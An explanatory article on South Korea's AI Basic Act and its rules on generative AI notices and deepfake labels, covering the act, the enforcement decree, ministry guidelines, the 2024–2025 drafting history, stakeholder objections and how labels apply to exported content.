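# Generative AI disclosure and deepfake labeling under South Korea's AI Basic Act

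## The act, its rules and the people it names

South Korea's AI Basic Act, a national law on artificial intelligence (AI), took effect on January 22, 2026. Its full title describes it as a framework act for developing AI and creating a foundation for trust. A good part of the act promotes development through support for data centers, training data and start-ups, and the rest mostly puts duties on companies. Article 31 requires companies that offer generative AI to tell users in advance that they are using it and to label what it produces, with a stricter rule for sound, images and video that people could mistake for reality. The Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry) administers the act. For at least the first year, it is holding off on investigations and fines except in cases of serious harm, such as loss of life.

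The National Assembly passed the act on December 26, 2024, and the government promulgated it in January 2025, a year before it took effect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, an analysis from early 2025, counts South Korea as the second jurisdiction, after the European Union, to enact a comprehensive AI law. English-language writers call the law both the "Basic Act" and the "Framework Act", two translations of the same Korean term. "Basic" is the more literal choice, according to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

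### Three levels of rules

The act gives little detail. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026), a law review article by a professor at Seoul National University, provides a literal translation of Article 31, which has four paragraphs. Three contain duties, and the fourth leaves the methods of notice and labeling, as well as the exceptions, to a presidential decree.

That decree, the Enforcement Decree, took effect on the same day as the act. It is legally binding on companies, but it can only fill in what the act leaves open. The government can amend it without a vote of the National Assembly. Its Article 23 covers notices and labels.

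The Transparency Guidelines, a science ministry document from January 2026, rank below the decree. The ministry assigned the drafting to the Telecommunications Technology Association, the country's standards body. Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* (2026), an entry in a tracker of digital regulation, dates the revised version to January 27, five days after the act took effect. The Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?* reported that the guidelines explain how to label AI content service by service. The guidelines are not binding, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from them, and a court may read the act differently.

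For an AI-made picture that a user downloads, Article 31(2) of the act requires the company to indicate that generative AI produced it but does not specify how. The decree allows either a label that people can perceive or a machine-readable label accompanied by at least one notice in text or speech. The guidelines give examples to follow, such as a small logo on the image. A company that left the picture unlabeled would breach the act, and one that hid a label in the file without ever telling the user would fall short of the decree. Putting a clearly visible logo somewhere the guidelines do not suggest would breach neither.

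The decree is legally binding and the ministry guidelines are not, though Eichen, in *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, describes both as "interpretive rather than legally binding". The difference matters because some of the most important interpretations of the act, including the one that determines which businesses Article 31 covers, appear only in the guidelines.

### Generative AI and deepfake output

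The act defines AI broadly, as the "electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities" such as learning, reasoning and understanding language. It defines generative AI more narrowly, as AI systems that create text, sound, images, video or other outputs by imitating the structure and characteristics of input data. *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, takes "input data" to mean the data that the system learns from, which is a more natural reading than the prompt that someone types in. The definition of generative AI sets no minimum system size and is not limited to a list of risky uses, so its wording covers a phone app that draws cartoon portraits as well as ChatGPT.

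High-impact AI means AI systems used in areas such as energy, health care, hiring and lending that may significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. It is relevant here only because the duty of advance notice also covers it.

Under Article 31(3), a deepfake output is a "virtual" sound, image or video that is difficult to distinguish from the real thing. This is broader than the everyday meaning of "deepfake" because the output doesn't have to imitate a real person, and nobody has to intend to deceive. A convincing AI-generated photograph of a street that does not exist would seem to qualify. The definition does not cover text, even if it reads as though a person wrote it.

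### Labels for people and labels for software

A human-perceivable label is one that a person can see or hear without any tool, such as a logo in the corner of a video, a spoken sentence at the start of an audio clip, or a line in the header of a document. A machine-readable label is one that only software can detect, usually metadata or an invisible watermark.

Metadata is information about a file that is stored inside the file. A photograph's metadata often includes the date and the camera model, and a document's includes the author's name. An image generator can write "made by AI" into a metadata field without changing the picture, and any program that reads that field will find the label. This method is easy and exact, but the label is easily lost because a screenshot copies the picture without its metadata.

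An invisible watermark is part of the picture or sound. In one simple design, the company keeps a secret pattern of plus and minus ones, one for each pixel, and uses it to brighten or darken each pixel by one step on a scale of 256, which nobody notices. To check a picture, software takes each pixel's brightness relative to the picture's average, multiplies it by the matching number in the pattern, and adds up the results. In an unmarked picture of a million pixels, the pluses and minuses mostly cancel out, and the total is typically tens of thousands above or below zero. In a marked picture, each pixel adds an extra one, so the total is close to a million. Because the signal is spread across the whole image, it can survive copying and mild compression. Cropping or resizing will misalign the pattern unless the design allows for that, and only software that has the pattern can find the mark.

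The company may choose between the two kinds of label for most AI content, but deepfake outputs must have a label that people can recognize themselves.

### Operators, users and affected people

Article 31 binds only "AI business operators", which the act divides into AI developers and AI-using business operators. An AI developer develops AI and provides it to others. In a newsletter on the content industry, Shin & Kim give the examples of Naver, the Korean search company, with its HyperCLOVA model, and OpenAI with ChatGPT. An AI-using business operator offers products or services that use a developer's AI. Shin & Kim's example is Wrtn Technologies, which offers a writing service built on AI models. Companies, public bodies and individuals can all be operators, and one company can be both types.

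The ministry's guidelines broaden the first category somewhat. According to Eichen, a company that modifies someone else's model enough to significantly affect its performance counts as developing AI, and so may a company that pays a contractor to build a system but controls the design. The law firm Cooley warns that the two Korean types do not correspond to "provider" and "deployer" in the EU's AI Act (roughly, the company that supplies an AI system and the one that uses it), and that a company in either European role could be either Korean type.

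A user is someone who receives an AI product or service. That plainly includes a person chatting with ChatGPT. Less obviously, it also includes a business that uses AI in its own work, and here the ministry's reading does a great deal. Park illustrates it with hiring software:

| Who | What they do | Role under the ministry's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | Develops the hiring software | AI developer and AI-using business operator |
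| Company B | Resells it | AI-using business operator |
| Company C | Uses it to pick new staff | User |
| Applicant D | Applies for a job at C | Affected person |

The act defines an AI-using business operator as one that provides products or services by using a developer's AI. The ministry emphasized "provides", which leaves out firms like Company C, although many had read "using" to cover them, as the EU law does. According to Park, the ministry's guideline on high-impact AI excludes businesses that use AI internally to develop their own products and businesses whose product is the AI-generated result. The second exclusion matters most for labels because it covers much of the media industry, along with the YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora, whom Shin & Kim class as a user.

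An affected person is someone affected by an AI product or service that they did not receive themselves. Besides job applicants, 김 (2026), in *‘영향받는 자’의 권리* ("The rights of affected persons"), gives the example of a patient whose hospital uses a cancer-diagnosis tool on them. The article, an interview with a director of the Institute for Digital Rights, a civil society group, describes the release of hospitals and companies from responsibility as the act's greatest flaw. According to Park, only one of the act's regulatory provisions protects affected people directly. It asks operators to try to assess how high-impact AI affects fundamental rights, and there is no penalty for failing to do so.

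For AI content, the closest equivalent to the job applicant is someone who comes across a video in a feed. Park finds it illogical to require notice to users, who already know they are using an AI tool, rather than to the people synthetic content might deceive. He has long argued for amending the act and led a group that drafted changes to it, but the text largely supports him on this point. The paragraphs on advance notice and on deepfakes both refer to users. The paragraph on ordinary labels doesn't specify an audience, which allows the ministry to partly address the problem in its guidelines. They call for a label on the content itself once it leaves the service that made it.

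It is not entirely clear which operator in a chain has to act. The article covers "AI business operators" without distinguishing between them. Eichen reads the duties as falling only on the AI-using business operator, and Shin & Kim similarly write that they apply to whoever ultimately delivers the service to end users. Yet in the firm's own example of film "de-aging", in which AI makes an actor look younger, the duties bind both the company that develops the technology and the one that sells the service to filmmakers. The question hardly arises for a company like OpenAI, which both builds its models and runs ChatGPT for the public, but it matters for a developer that only supplies models to other businesses.

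### The three duties

Leaving the methods and exceptions aside, Article 31 asks this of an AI business operator:

- **Advance notice, Article 31(1).** An operator whose product or service uses generative or high-impact AI must tell users beforehand that it runs on such AI.
- **Labels, Article 31(2).** An operator that provides generative AI, or a product or service using it, must indicate that the output came from generative AI.
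- **Deepfake outputs, Article 31(3).** An operator that provides deepfake outputs must tell users, or label the outputs, in a way that lets them clearly recognize that an AI system made them, with some leeway for art.

All three duties can apply to one service. The operator of a public video generator must disclose that the service uses generative AI and label its clips, with a stricter rule for clips that look real.

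### Companies outside South Korea

Article 4 extends the act to conduct abroad that affects the South Korean market or users in the country. The article exempts only AI used solely for national defense or security. A company that runs a chatbot or image generator from California and makes it available to people in Seoul therefore owes them the same notices and labels as a Korean company. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, calls transparency the most immediate compliance issue that foreign AI companies are likely to face and advises American firms to prepare their notices in Korean.

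Article 4's further reach is less certain. Working from the statute alone, before the decree existed, the Future of Privacy Forum thought an indirect effect on the Korean market might be enough for the act to apply, even if nobody had put the AI system on sale there. That could give the act a wider reach than the EU law.

Some foreign companies must also appoint a domestic agent, a representative with an address or place of business in South Korea. Article 36 of the act creates the requirement and Article 29 of the decree sets the thresholds. It applies to an operator that has no address or office in the country and meets any one of these conditions:

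- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
- an average of at least one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year;
- a past fine for disobeying an order from the science ministry to stop or correct a violation.

The second condition is by far the easiest to meet, and a mid-sized AI company could meet it without being well known in South Korea. A company that meets none of the conditions doesn't need an agent, but Article 31 still applies to it in full.

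The agent's listed tasks have little to do with labels. Shin & Kim name three: submitting the safety results that the act requires for very large AI systems, asking the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and supporting the safety measures for high-impact systems. Cooley adds that the agent answers government inquiries, which could include one about a missing label.

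## How the labeling duty was written, 2024 to 2025

### From the deepfake cases to the act

A scandal over sexual deepfakes strongly influenced the labeling duty. In 2024, South Koreans were using AI on the messaging app Telegram to make sexually explicit content, mostly of underage girls, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Seungmin Helen Lee's 2026 overview for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. The police responded with a seven-month crackdown. It was still under way in January 2025, when Andrews's *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation* described the new law for an association of privacy professionals.

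On August 28, 2024, Kim Nam-chul, a director general at the science ministry, told a forum on generative AI that the ministry was preparing to put a watermark rule in the AI Basic Act, then still a bill. Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Promote Legislation on Generative AI Watermark* reported that he presented the rule as an answer to deepfakes and fake news. He also admitted that it had limits, because Telegram has no servers in Korea and the authorities have trouble acting there even when they know someone is breaking the law. Kim wanted schools to teach children to reject such behavior. The ministry had also been researching ways to detect and block deepfakes since 2022.

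A duty on companies could do little about the Telegram cases. Someone who makes a sexual image of a classmate is a user, whom Article 31 does not bind, and has good reason to remove a label. Lee notes that the act would put a watermark on such an image without protecting the person in it. Criminal law does more to address these images. A 2024 law made it a crime to view sexually explicit deepfakes, and another law punishes people who make them for distribution. The watermark rule had the more modest use of helping people recognize AI content from ordinary commercial tools.

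The bill predates the scandal, and Park traces it to a government AI strategy of December 2019. Lawmakers proposed eleven versions in the 2020–2024 session of the National Assembly, and a subcommittee approved a merged text in February 2023, but it lapsed when the session ended. Civic groups and the National Human Rights Commission, a state body, had objected to the bill's principle of "allow first, regulate later", which the ministry wanted to keep. A privacy lawyer whom Andrews interviewed said that concerns about generative AI and deepfakes also held the bill back. Deepfakes later gave the ministry an argument for the second bill.

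In the next session, lawmakers introduced nineteen bills, and the Assembly's science committee merged them on November 26, 2024. The "allow first" principle disappeared during the review. On December 17 the merged bill reached the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, whose members disagreed about its scope and about copyright in training data. The ministry answered that follow-up legislation could deal with such points, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*. Park quotes the committee's chairman from the minutes as also wanting to pass the bill first and fix any unfinished parts by amendment.

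Nine days later, 260 of the 264 lawmakers voting approved it. The bill had support from all parties despite the political crisis that followed President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law only weeks before. The government promulgated it on January 21, 2025, as Act No. 20676 (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). When the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) announced the vote, it described the act in three parts, with new institutions and support for industry before the rules on high-impact and generative AI.

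### The drafts of 2025

The act required companies to label AI output but left the method and the exceptions to the Enforcement Decree. In January 2025 the ministry set up a task force of about 80 experts to write the decree and the other lower-level rules. At a National Assembly hearing in February, the chairman of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, an industry group, asked for gradual application and for a decree that clearly defined whom it regulated. Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* reported that watermarks were among the industry's concerns. By April, companies also wanted to know who would be responsible for a missing watermark, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*.

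The ministry had planned to release drafts by the end of June but missed that date. Meanwhile, Hwang Jeonga, one of the few former scientists on the science committee, proposed delaying the act by three years. The committee did not support her bill.

The first draft of the decree came out on September 8, 2025. The ministry presented it to the National AI Strategy Committee, a presidential body, as "minimum necessary regulation", according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. The transparency rules were in Article 22, which became Article 23 in the final decree. The one-sentence paragraph on ordinary labels let operators use a format that either people or machines could read, so an invisible watermark alone would have been enough.

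Draft guidelines followed on September 17. Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025), a newsletter from a Korean law firm, describes them as requiring labels that were "both human- and machine-readable". Taken literally, that would have been far stricter than the final decree, because every AI-made picture would have needed both a visible mark and a hidden one. On this reading, the ministry only later let companies choose between the two.

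The summary is probably a mistake. The draft decree, which ranked above the guidelines, used the word "or". The software trade group BSA (2025), whose members include Microsoft, Adobe and OpenAI, printed the September and November texts of the decree side by side in its comments to the ministry. According to BSA, the draft guidelines also accepted an invisible label that software could verify. The trade group CCIA and the think tank ITIF, which also commented on the September draft, understood it the same way. The ministry most likely never proposed to require both kinds of label, and its rule on ordinary labels became stricter after September.

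That change came with a new draft on November 12, which opened a 40-day comment period ending on December 22. The draft still let companies choose between the two kinds of label, but a company that chose a machine-readable one also had to tell people at least once, in text, speech or a similar way, that generative AI had made the output. If an app draws cartoon portraits and writes "made by AI" into each file's metadata, the metadata would have been enough in September, but under the November draft the app would also have needed a message that its users could see or hear.

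The November draft also dealt with realistic images, sound and video, which fall under both the ordinary rule in Article 31(2) and the deepfake rule in Article 31(3). If a company marked such an output clearly enough to meet Article 31(3), Article 31(2) no longer applied to that output. CCIA had made a similar request after the September draft, asking that one clear label satisfy both paragraphs.

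BSA asked the ministry to restore the September wording. It considered the extra notice redundant and thought it would discourage use of C2PA, an industry standard for recording the content's origin and changes in a file's metadata. BSA also found "at least once" hard to apply to a service that produces output continuously. For example, it was unclear whether a long chat with dozens of pictures would need one notice at the start or one for each picture. BSA expected companies to show too many notices and users to stop paying attention to them.

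The objection about repeated outputs is fair because the draft sentence does not address it. The complaint about redundancy is weaker, since people who never check metadata learn nothing from it, and most services can easily show a short message. The notice has a different weakness. The November wording did not require it to be part of the file, so it could be shown only to the person who made the picture and not to anyone who saw the picture later. Park sees no sound reason to force visible or audible notices on users who already know they are dealing with AI.

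The condition stayed in. MLex's *South Korea says AI Act enforcement decree to be finalized soon* (2025) reported that on December 24 the ministry named transparency as one of the five issues that had drawn the most comments, but planned only minor amendments. Park writes that the chair of the Assembly's science committee directed the ministry to add the extra notice. He cites only the decree itself, which contains the rule but doesn't show who asked for it.

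| Date | Text | Label on ordinary AI output |
|---|---|---|
| December 26, 2024 | Act as passed | Required, with the method left to the decree |
| September 8, 2025 | First draft decree | Readable by people or by machines |
| September 17, 2025 | Draft guidelines | Probably the same choice, though one summary has "both" |
| November 12, 2025 | Second draft decree | Human-perceivable, or machine-readable plus at least one notice |
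| January 2026 | Final decree | The same choice as in November |

The rule for deepfake outputs may have changed in a similar way. According to BSA, the draft open for comment in December let companies mark them in a way users could easily check by sight, by hearing or with software. Park reads the final decree as accepting only labels that people can perceive.

Companies had very little time to read the finished text. Park dates the final decree to January 21, 2026, one day before it took effect. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2025) had planned to accept comments on the drafts of the decree, notices and guidelines until that same day.

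### Who should have to label

Much of the argument over the drafts was about who should carry the duty. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a Washington-based group that represents technology companies, wanted the notice and labeling duties to fall only on "deployers", meaning companies that build AI into services for the public. A developer that licenses its model to others, especially from abroad, often cannot see what they do with it. The customer may retrain the model, combine it with other software and design the screen on which the output appears. CCIA argued that only the customer knows enough to write a notice that makes sense to the service's users.

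This is a good argument for on-screen notices and visible labels, but it is less convincing for invisible watermarks, because a developer that runs its own model can add one before any customer receives the output. The EU's AI Act divides the work in roughly this way. As Park describes it, the provider adds the machine-readable mark and the deployer adds the label for people.

BSA wanted to move the deepfake duty to whoever publishes the content, and to apply it only once the content becomes public, because a toolmaker cannot know whether viewers will take a clip for real. A film student and a fraudster may ask for the same video. A company that had to guess would label nearly everything, and BSA thought people would then stop distinguishing a lightly edited photograph from a fabricated one. Publishers do know the context better, but those who want to deceive are the least likely to add a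 label, whereas a toolmaker can label every file automatically. The ministry also could not have moved the duty by decree to publishers who are not AI business operators, because Article 31(3) places it on those operators.

Civic groups complained that the duties covered too few businesses. Sangeun Lee (2025), in *S. Korea*, a newspaper article from the November comment period, cited hospitals, employers and banks as examples. The draft classed them only as users, so they did not have to explain their use of AI to patients, applicants or borrowers.

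These examples concern high-impact AI, but the same reading limits the labeling duty. An advertising agency that uses another company's generator to make a lifelike video and then publishes it would normally be a user. Article 31 would require the generator's operator to label the video but would impose no duty on the agency, although the agency decides what the public sees.

The groups also objected to the ministry's plan to delay fines by at least a year, because people would be exposed to AI from the first day while companies that ignored the new duties would have little to fear. Oh Byung-il, director of the Digital Justice Network, complained more broadly that the act, unlike the EU law, bans no use of AI. In September, the National Human Rights Commission had urged caution about postponing the act's rules, and in December it recommended changes to the draft decree.

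CCIA and the civic groups wanted very different laws, CCIA to relieve developers and the civic groups to protect the public, but both disliked the ministry's broad definition of a user. CCIA asked the ministry to limit the term to the person who finally receives the service and to exclude businesses that build AI into their own services. Either approach would have given more of the responsibility to the businesses that put AI to use.

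The ministry's case for its narrower approach rests mainly on the burden of compliance. AI is spreading through every industry, and a rule for all businesses that use it would reach clinics, shops and small studios with no legal staff. A rule for companies that supply AI tools reaches far fewer businesses and still applies when a file is created. Even among AI start-ups, 98% of the 101 in a December 2025 survey cited by Seungmin Helen Lee did not feel ready to comply. The ministry could also point to more than 70 consultations with industry and civic groups, by Bae, Kim & Lee's count. It said that clear criteria in the decree would lower companies' risks and make the system more predictable, according to Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*.

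CCIA got part of what it wanted. The Asia Business Daily reported in January 2026 that the final guidelines apply the transparency duties to companies that offer AI products or services directly to users. A developer that only supplies models to other businesses can cite the guidelines in its defense, though they are not binding. The civic groups fared worse, since businesses that use AI in their own work were still classed as users and the ministry kept the delay in fines.

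### Whether labels are the right tool

In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued that the National Assembly should remove mandatory disclosure from Article 31 entirely. ITIF approves of much of the act, including its national strategy and support for industry, but called mandatory labeling blunt because one rule covers harmless and harmful content alike.

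Part of its argument is that people can strip watermarks and other marks, so those who intend harm will go on spreading unlabeled content. Kim had conceded a similar point in 2024, when he said the law could hardly reach Telegram.

ITIF also argued that partial labeling can mislead. South Koreans who get used to labels on content from services that obey the act might assume that an unlabeled AI picture on a foreign platform is real. If many people reason like this, labeling some AI content makes the rest more believable, and the duty does harm even though every label is accurate. ITIF supports this claim by reasoning and did not measure the effect.

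Finally, ITIF held that labels do not address the actual harms. A label does not stop harassment, return a stolen work to its owner or correct a false story. ITIF preferred voluntary standards such as C2PA, education in judging digital content, and separate rules for campaigns, copyright and online abuse. South Korea already had some targeted rules, including its criminal law on sexual deepfakes and a ban on election-related deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote. Labels therefore added to targeted rules, and the choice between them was less stark than ITIF suggested. Its objection still matters for content that no targeted rule covers, where labeling has to be justified by its own benefits.

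In January 2026 the ministry called watermarks "a minimum safety measure" against the misuse of deepfakes and said they were part of a global trend. The best argument for the duty is that many people who share AI pictures don't mean to deceive anyone and won't bother to remove a mark, so a label that the tool adds by default informs other viewers with little effort. Determined abusers will get around the label, and the police will still have to deal with them.

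### Park's critique of Article 31

Park argues that Article 31 contains mistakes that call for an amendment, and he objects that the ministry instead "maneuvered" around them with the decree and the guidelines. He names three mistakes: the two paragraphs on labels duplicate each other, the duties protect the wrong people, and the act does not define the technical means of disclosure. Readers can check each claim against his own translation of the article.

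He calls the duplication a drafting error. The two paragraphs do overlap, because a realistic picture from an image generator falls under both. But they are not the same rule:

- Article 31(2) also covers text and obvious cartoons, which Article 31(3) leaves out.
- Article 31(3) applies to outputs of any AI system, whether or not it counts as generative AI.
- Article 31(3) demands that users can "clearly recognize" that AI made the output. Article 31(2) only demands an indication.
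- Only Article 31(3) gives some leeway to art.

Articles 31(2) and 31(3) look like a general rule and a stricter special rule, which is a common way to write a statute. The problem is that the act does not specify which rule prevails when both apply. If a video tool produces a lifelike scene for a film, Article 31(3) would allow a discreet notice that does not spoil the viewing, but Article 31(2) has no such exception and could still require an ordinary label. The November draft solved this by exempting companies from the ordinary rule whenever they met the deepfake rule. Park is right that the text needed repair, but "redundant" is too strong a description.

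The text supports Park on which group is protected, except for ordinary labels, where it specifies no audience. In its guidelines, the ministry asked for a label on exported output, such as a downloaded picture, but accepted an on-screen logo or line of text for output that stays inside the service.

The guidelines fit the statute easily for ordinary labels, but for deepfakes they go further than the wording of Article 31(3), which lets a company either "notify or indicate". Under that wording, a company could tell its user clearly on the screen that a video is AI-generated, leave the downloaded file unmarked, and argue that it had complied with the act. That would not be enough under the guidelines. Park's charge of lawmaking by guideline is most persuasive here, because the distinction between on-screen and downloaded content comes from a document that does not bind the courts.

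The missing technical details are hardly an error, because Article 31(4) leaves them to the decree, as Park notes earlier in his article. The ministry was doing what the Assembly had asked when it chose between visible and invisible labels. Article 31(4) also gives it a good basis for settling the overlap between the two. But leaving so much to the decree meant that companies could not know the final method until just before they had to use it.

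Park also doubts that the decree's methods of advance notice satisfy Article 31(1). The act requires a company to notify the user beforehand, while the decree accepts general disclosure, for example in the terms of use or on packaging. The text leaves room for both views, because terms of use come before the service, but a sentence that few people read is a weak form of notification. A court would have to decide whether the government's power to set the details of the notice allows it to accept general disclosure.

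His most serious criticism is that the act does not apply to end users, who, he writes, are responsible for most deepfakes. The decree could not have fixed this. Whether it is a mistake depends on the purpose of Article 31. The article binds the right companies if the aim is to make commercial tools label their output, but it does not cover the people who made the images in the Telegram cases, which the ministry had used to introduce the idea in August 2024.

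Park attributes the flaws to haste and a lack of expertise. He argues that the ministry put quick passage ahead of a coherent text. Of the science committee's twenty members, eleven were former journalists and three had a background in science or technology, and disputes over broadcasting took up much of the committee's attention. The chairman's remark in December 2024 about repairing the bill later is consistent with Park's claim of haste. The committee's makeup is weaker evidence because it can't show how a particular sentence was written.

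The presidential AI council has since told the ministry to improve the act's transparency provisions. This lends Park's view some official weight but does not independently confirm it, because Park belongs to one of the council's divisions. He also writes that the prototype for the council's instructions was a draft from the subcommittee he chaired at a scholarly association.

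## Advance notice and ordinary labels since January 2026, and what is exempt

Companies have had to follow the rules on notices and labels since January 22, 2026. Their wording appears not to have changed since then, although lawmakers have amended other parts of the act.

The National Assembly passed the amendment, Act No. 21311, on December 30, 2025, and the government promulgated it on January 20, 2026, two days before the original act took effect. Some of its provisions applied almost immediately, and the rest were due on July 21, 2026, together with changes to the Enforcement Decree. Shin & Kim's newsletter on the draft of those changes, *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), lists five subjects: which groups count as having poor access to AI, government purchasing of AI products, subsidies for using them, investment in start-ups, and AI research institutes. It lists no change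 to Article 23 of the decree.

The amended act still has an Article 31 on transparency, alongside new articles on subsidies and research institutes, according to a table of contents published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026). The table of contents doesn't show whether the text of Article 31 has changed, but Korean press reports from August and September 2026 describe the same choice of labels that the ministry announced in January.

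### Advance notice

The advance notice duty in Article 31(1) applies to the product or service rather than its output, so it covers some AI that makes no content. The seller of a hiring tool that ranks applicants may have nothing to label, but it must still tell the employers who use the tool that it runs on high-impact AI.

Article 23(1) of the decree deals with how to give this notice. Shin & Kim's *The AI Basic Act and the Content Industry* (2026), which works through the Transparency Guidelines, gives three places for it:

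- the terms of use, the sign-up process or a contract;
- the screen, for software and mobile apps;
- for an offline service, the place where the company provides it, at a spot where people can clearly see the notice before they start.

In their other newsletter on the act, Shin & Kim also mention user manuals.

A company needs only one of these. A sentence in the terms of use costs the least but is the most open to Park's objection that general disclosure may not really notify anyone. The guidelines also accept an on-screen notice as a label for output that stays inside the service. The offline option would suit, for example, a photo booth that redraws customers as cartoon characters, where a sign beside the payment screen should be enough.

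The notice can be very short, since Article 31(1) does not require the company to name the model or explain how it works.

### Two ways to label ordinary output

Article 23(2) of the decree allows the labeling duty in Article 31(2) of the Act to be met with either a human-perceivable label alone or a machine-readable label plus at least one message in text or speech. The November draft offered the same choice.

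This choice has confused some lawyers. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* ("Gaps in interpretation throughout the AI Basic Act") (조, 2026) quotes an unnamed legal expert who notes that the guidelines set out visible and invisible methods, while the act does not distinguish between them. The problem is smaller than it sounds because the binding decree offers the same choice.

The timing of the extra message has a weaker legal basis. According to Shin & Kim's summary, the decree requires a message "at least once" but doesn't specify when. Under the guidelines, a company that relies on metadata or another invisible label must give the message when the user downloads the file. If an app hides a label in every picture but tells users about it only when they sign up, its operator could argue that this satisfies the decree, although it plainly departs from the guidelines. The ministry's timing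 is more useful to users, who may save a picture months after signing up, but a court would not have to adopt it.

Each labeling method has drawbacks. A logo gets in the way if someone wants to use the picture in an invitation or a presentation, and users can crop the logo out. Metadata leaves the picture without a visible mark, but companies have complained that having to add a message makes invisible labels impractical.

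The European Union requires more than South Korea does. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has required machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, video and audio. Businesses that use AI must separately add labels for people to deepfakes and to some AI-written texts on public affairs. 김 (2026), in *EU, AI법 투명성 구체화…"한국, 책임 주체·면제 기준 보완 필요* ("EU spells out AI Act transparency"), quotes Jeong Won-jun, a researcher at the Korean law firm Lee & Ko, as saying that the EU designed the technical marks and the notices for people so that neither can replace the other. South Korea accepts either one for ordinary output. A company that puts a small logo on each picture and nothing in the file complies with the Korean rule, although software that checks for hidden marks would find none.

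### Output that stays inside a service

Only the guidelines treat a picture shown in a chatbot differently from the same picture saved in someone's photo folder. The Asia Business Daily reported that companies had told the ministry the act and decree alone were hard to apply in practice, so the ministry organized the guidelines around how AI services operate.

It makes sense to be more lenient inside a service because anyone who sees the output there also sees the company's own screen, where a notice can reach every viewer. A separate mark on each output would often add little. Some services also generate content continuously, and players would soon tire of a game character that announced it was AI before every sentence. Once someone downloads the output or shares it elsewhere, the next viewer no longer sees the company's screen and may not know which tool made the output, so only a label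 on the output itself can help.

The guidelines allow the following methods inside a service, as Shin & Kim summarize them:

| Service | How the company can inform users |
|---|---|
| Chatbots and other conversation services | A notice at the start, a logo that stays in the chat window, or an on-screen statement that an AI model generates data in real time. A tooltip is acceptable if there is too little room for text. |
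| Voice assistants | A spoken or on-screen notice before use. For appliances, a statement on the outside of the product. |
| Games and metaverse services (shared virtual worlds) | An AI character's name, or its first conversation with the player, makes clear that it is AI. If the game has AI-generated voices, a notice at login. |
| Office tools, such as writing assistants | A logo in the interface and a notice before use. |

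Some of the chatbot methods are more informative than others. A notice at the start or a permanent logo is easy to understand. The statement that a model "generates real-time data" is vaguer, and someone unfamiliar with the technology might not realize it means a machine is writing the replies. A tooltip is a short text that appears only when the user rests the pointer on part of the screen or presses a button.

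Conversation services include more than general chatbots. Shin & Kim expect the category to cover, for example, a virtual pop star that uses AI to talk with fans. The entertainment company would have to tell fans that they are talking to AI.

The guidelines partly address BSA's complaint about repeated notices in services that produce output continuously. When a user starts an exchange by calling on a voice assistant, the company does not have to repeat the notice for every reply.

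Similarly, the company doesn't need to label each output of an office tool. For example, an employee who asks a writing assistant for three versions of an email can read them on screen without a label on each. This relief seems to end when the user exports the text as a file, because the guidelines list it only among the rules for output inside a service. If so, it would help little with a tool whose main purpose is to produce reports for other people to read.

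### Exported output

When a company lets users download or share AI output, it must label the output itself, even if it has already told them on the screen. The guidelines give examples for each type of file:

| Exported output | Label that people can perceive | Machine-readable label |
|---|---|---|
| Text file | A line in the document's header | File metadata |
| Computer code | A comment in the code or a statement in the project description | No separate example |
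| Image | A logo in the picture | Invisible watermark or metadata |
| Ordinary video | A logo on part of the screen or a notice at the start | Invisible watermark or metadata |
| Ordinary audio | A brief spoken notice at the start | Audio watermark or metadata |
| Slides and other formats | A statement in the header, near the beginning or on the first slide | Metadata, such as the author field |

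A company that relies on the last column must also give the message at download. Lifelike images, sound and video need a label that people can perceive.

Some of these labels are easily lost in normal use. An ordinary recording needs only a short announcement at the start, so people who begin listening halfway through or hear a clip from the middle will miss it. A comment in a program's code informs the next programmer but not the people who use the finished program, because compilers usually discard comments.

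The example for text applies when the company provides the text as a file. Many people will instead copy a chatbot's answer and paste it into an email or a social media post, where there may be no header or metadata to hold a label. A company could automatically add a sentence to the copied text, but the published example does not require one. The stricter treatment of exported output may therefore exclude much of the text that users take out of a service.

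If the cartoon photo booth gives the customer a paper print, metadata is useless and many invisible watermarks would be hard to check, so a small printed logo would be the natural choice. The guidelines' list of file types does not cover printed output.

Which set of rules applies also depends on what counts as an export. Shin & Kim write in the Korean version of their newsletter that the stricter rule applies when the company provides a function for taking the output out of the service. A download button clearly qualifies. Taking a screenshot with a phone's own controls seems not to, since the company did not provide those controls and may not know that anyone used them.

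Games make this harder, because many have their own buttons for saving screenshots and sharing recordings. *AI로 만든 게임 스샷도 워터마크 표시하나요?* ("Do AI-made game screenshots need a watermark too?") (문, 2026) reports that at a seminar in August 2026, Jung Ho-sun, a lawyer at the firm Hwawoo, argued against requiring a label on such files. Because a game combines so many pieces of art and sound, Jung considered it technically almost impossible to watermark them all perfectly in real time. Jung also argued that screenshots and recordings are a side function that lets players keep a record of their play, so labeling every file would go further than the purpose of the act requires. In Jung's view, a studio can defend itself well enough with internal records of how it used AI and a general notice, on the loading screen or in the terms, that AI helped make some of the backgrounds and characters.

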